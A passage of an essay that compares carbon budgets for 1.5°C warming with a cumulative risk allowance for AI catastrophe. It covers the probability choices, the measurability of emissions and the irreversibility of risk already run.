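With a 50% chance of staying within the limit, choosing 2°C instead of 1.5°C makes the budget eight times as large. Accepting a 50% chance instead of 83% makes the 1.5°C budget more than four times as large. These choices are as open to dispute as the choice of a 10% risk allowance, and facts about the atmosphere don't determine them. But once people have made them, scientists can calculate the budget in tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C somewhat higher, at 150 billion tonnes. The two figures differ by about half a year of emissions, which is tiny compared with the range of forecasts about AI.

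The commenter on risk contracts thought that carbon dioxide suits a budget because it is easy to measure and because each emitter's effect is roughly proportional to the amount emitted. Log units give risk the second property, since equal hazards then use up equal amounts of the budget, but they don't make risk easier to measure. The Global Carbon Project puts this year's carbon dioxide emissions at 43.3 billion tonnes. The concentration in the air will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level. Later generations can check past emissions accounts by testing the air, but they can't check past risk this way because a danger that came to nothing leaves no such trace.

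People can measure carbon emissions but have to estimate how much warming they cause. For AI risk, the formula that converts total hazard into a probability of survival is exact, so the uncertainty is in the hazard itself, which people have to guess.

Probability also enters the two budgets differently. Raising future emissions from 30 to 80 billion tonnes, a difference of a little over a year's emissions, lowers the chance of staying below 1.5°C from 83% to 67%. The risk from every tonne depends on the same unknown, the climate's sensitivity, so the tonnes are not separate gambles. People learn more about that sensitivity as the planet warms and can still respond if it proves high, whereas nobody can revise a plan after extinction.

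A carbon budget can also go below zero and, in principle, recover. If warming passes 1.5°C, removing carbon dioxide from the air could bring it back down, though this becomes less reliable after a large overshoot. At present, machines and other new methods remove less each year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. Carbon removal can still undo part of a past draw, whereas safety work can make later draws on a risk allowance smaller but cannot reduce a risk that people have already run.
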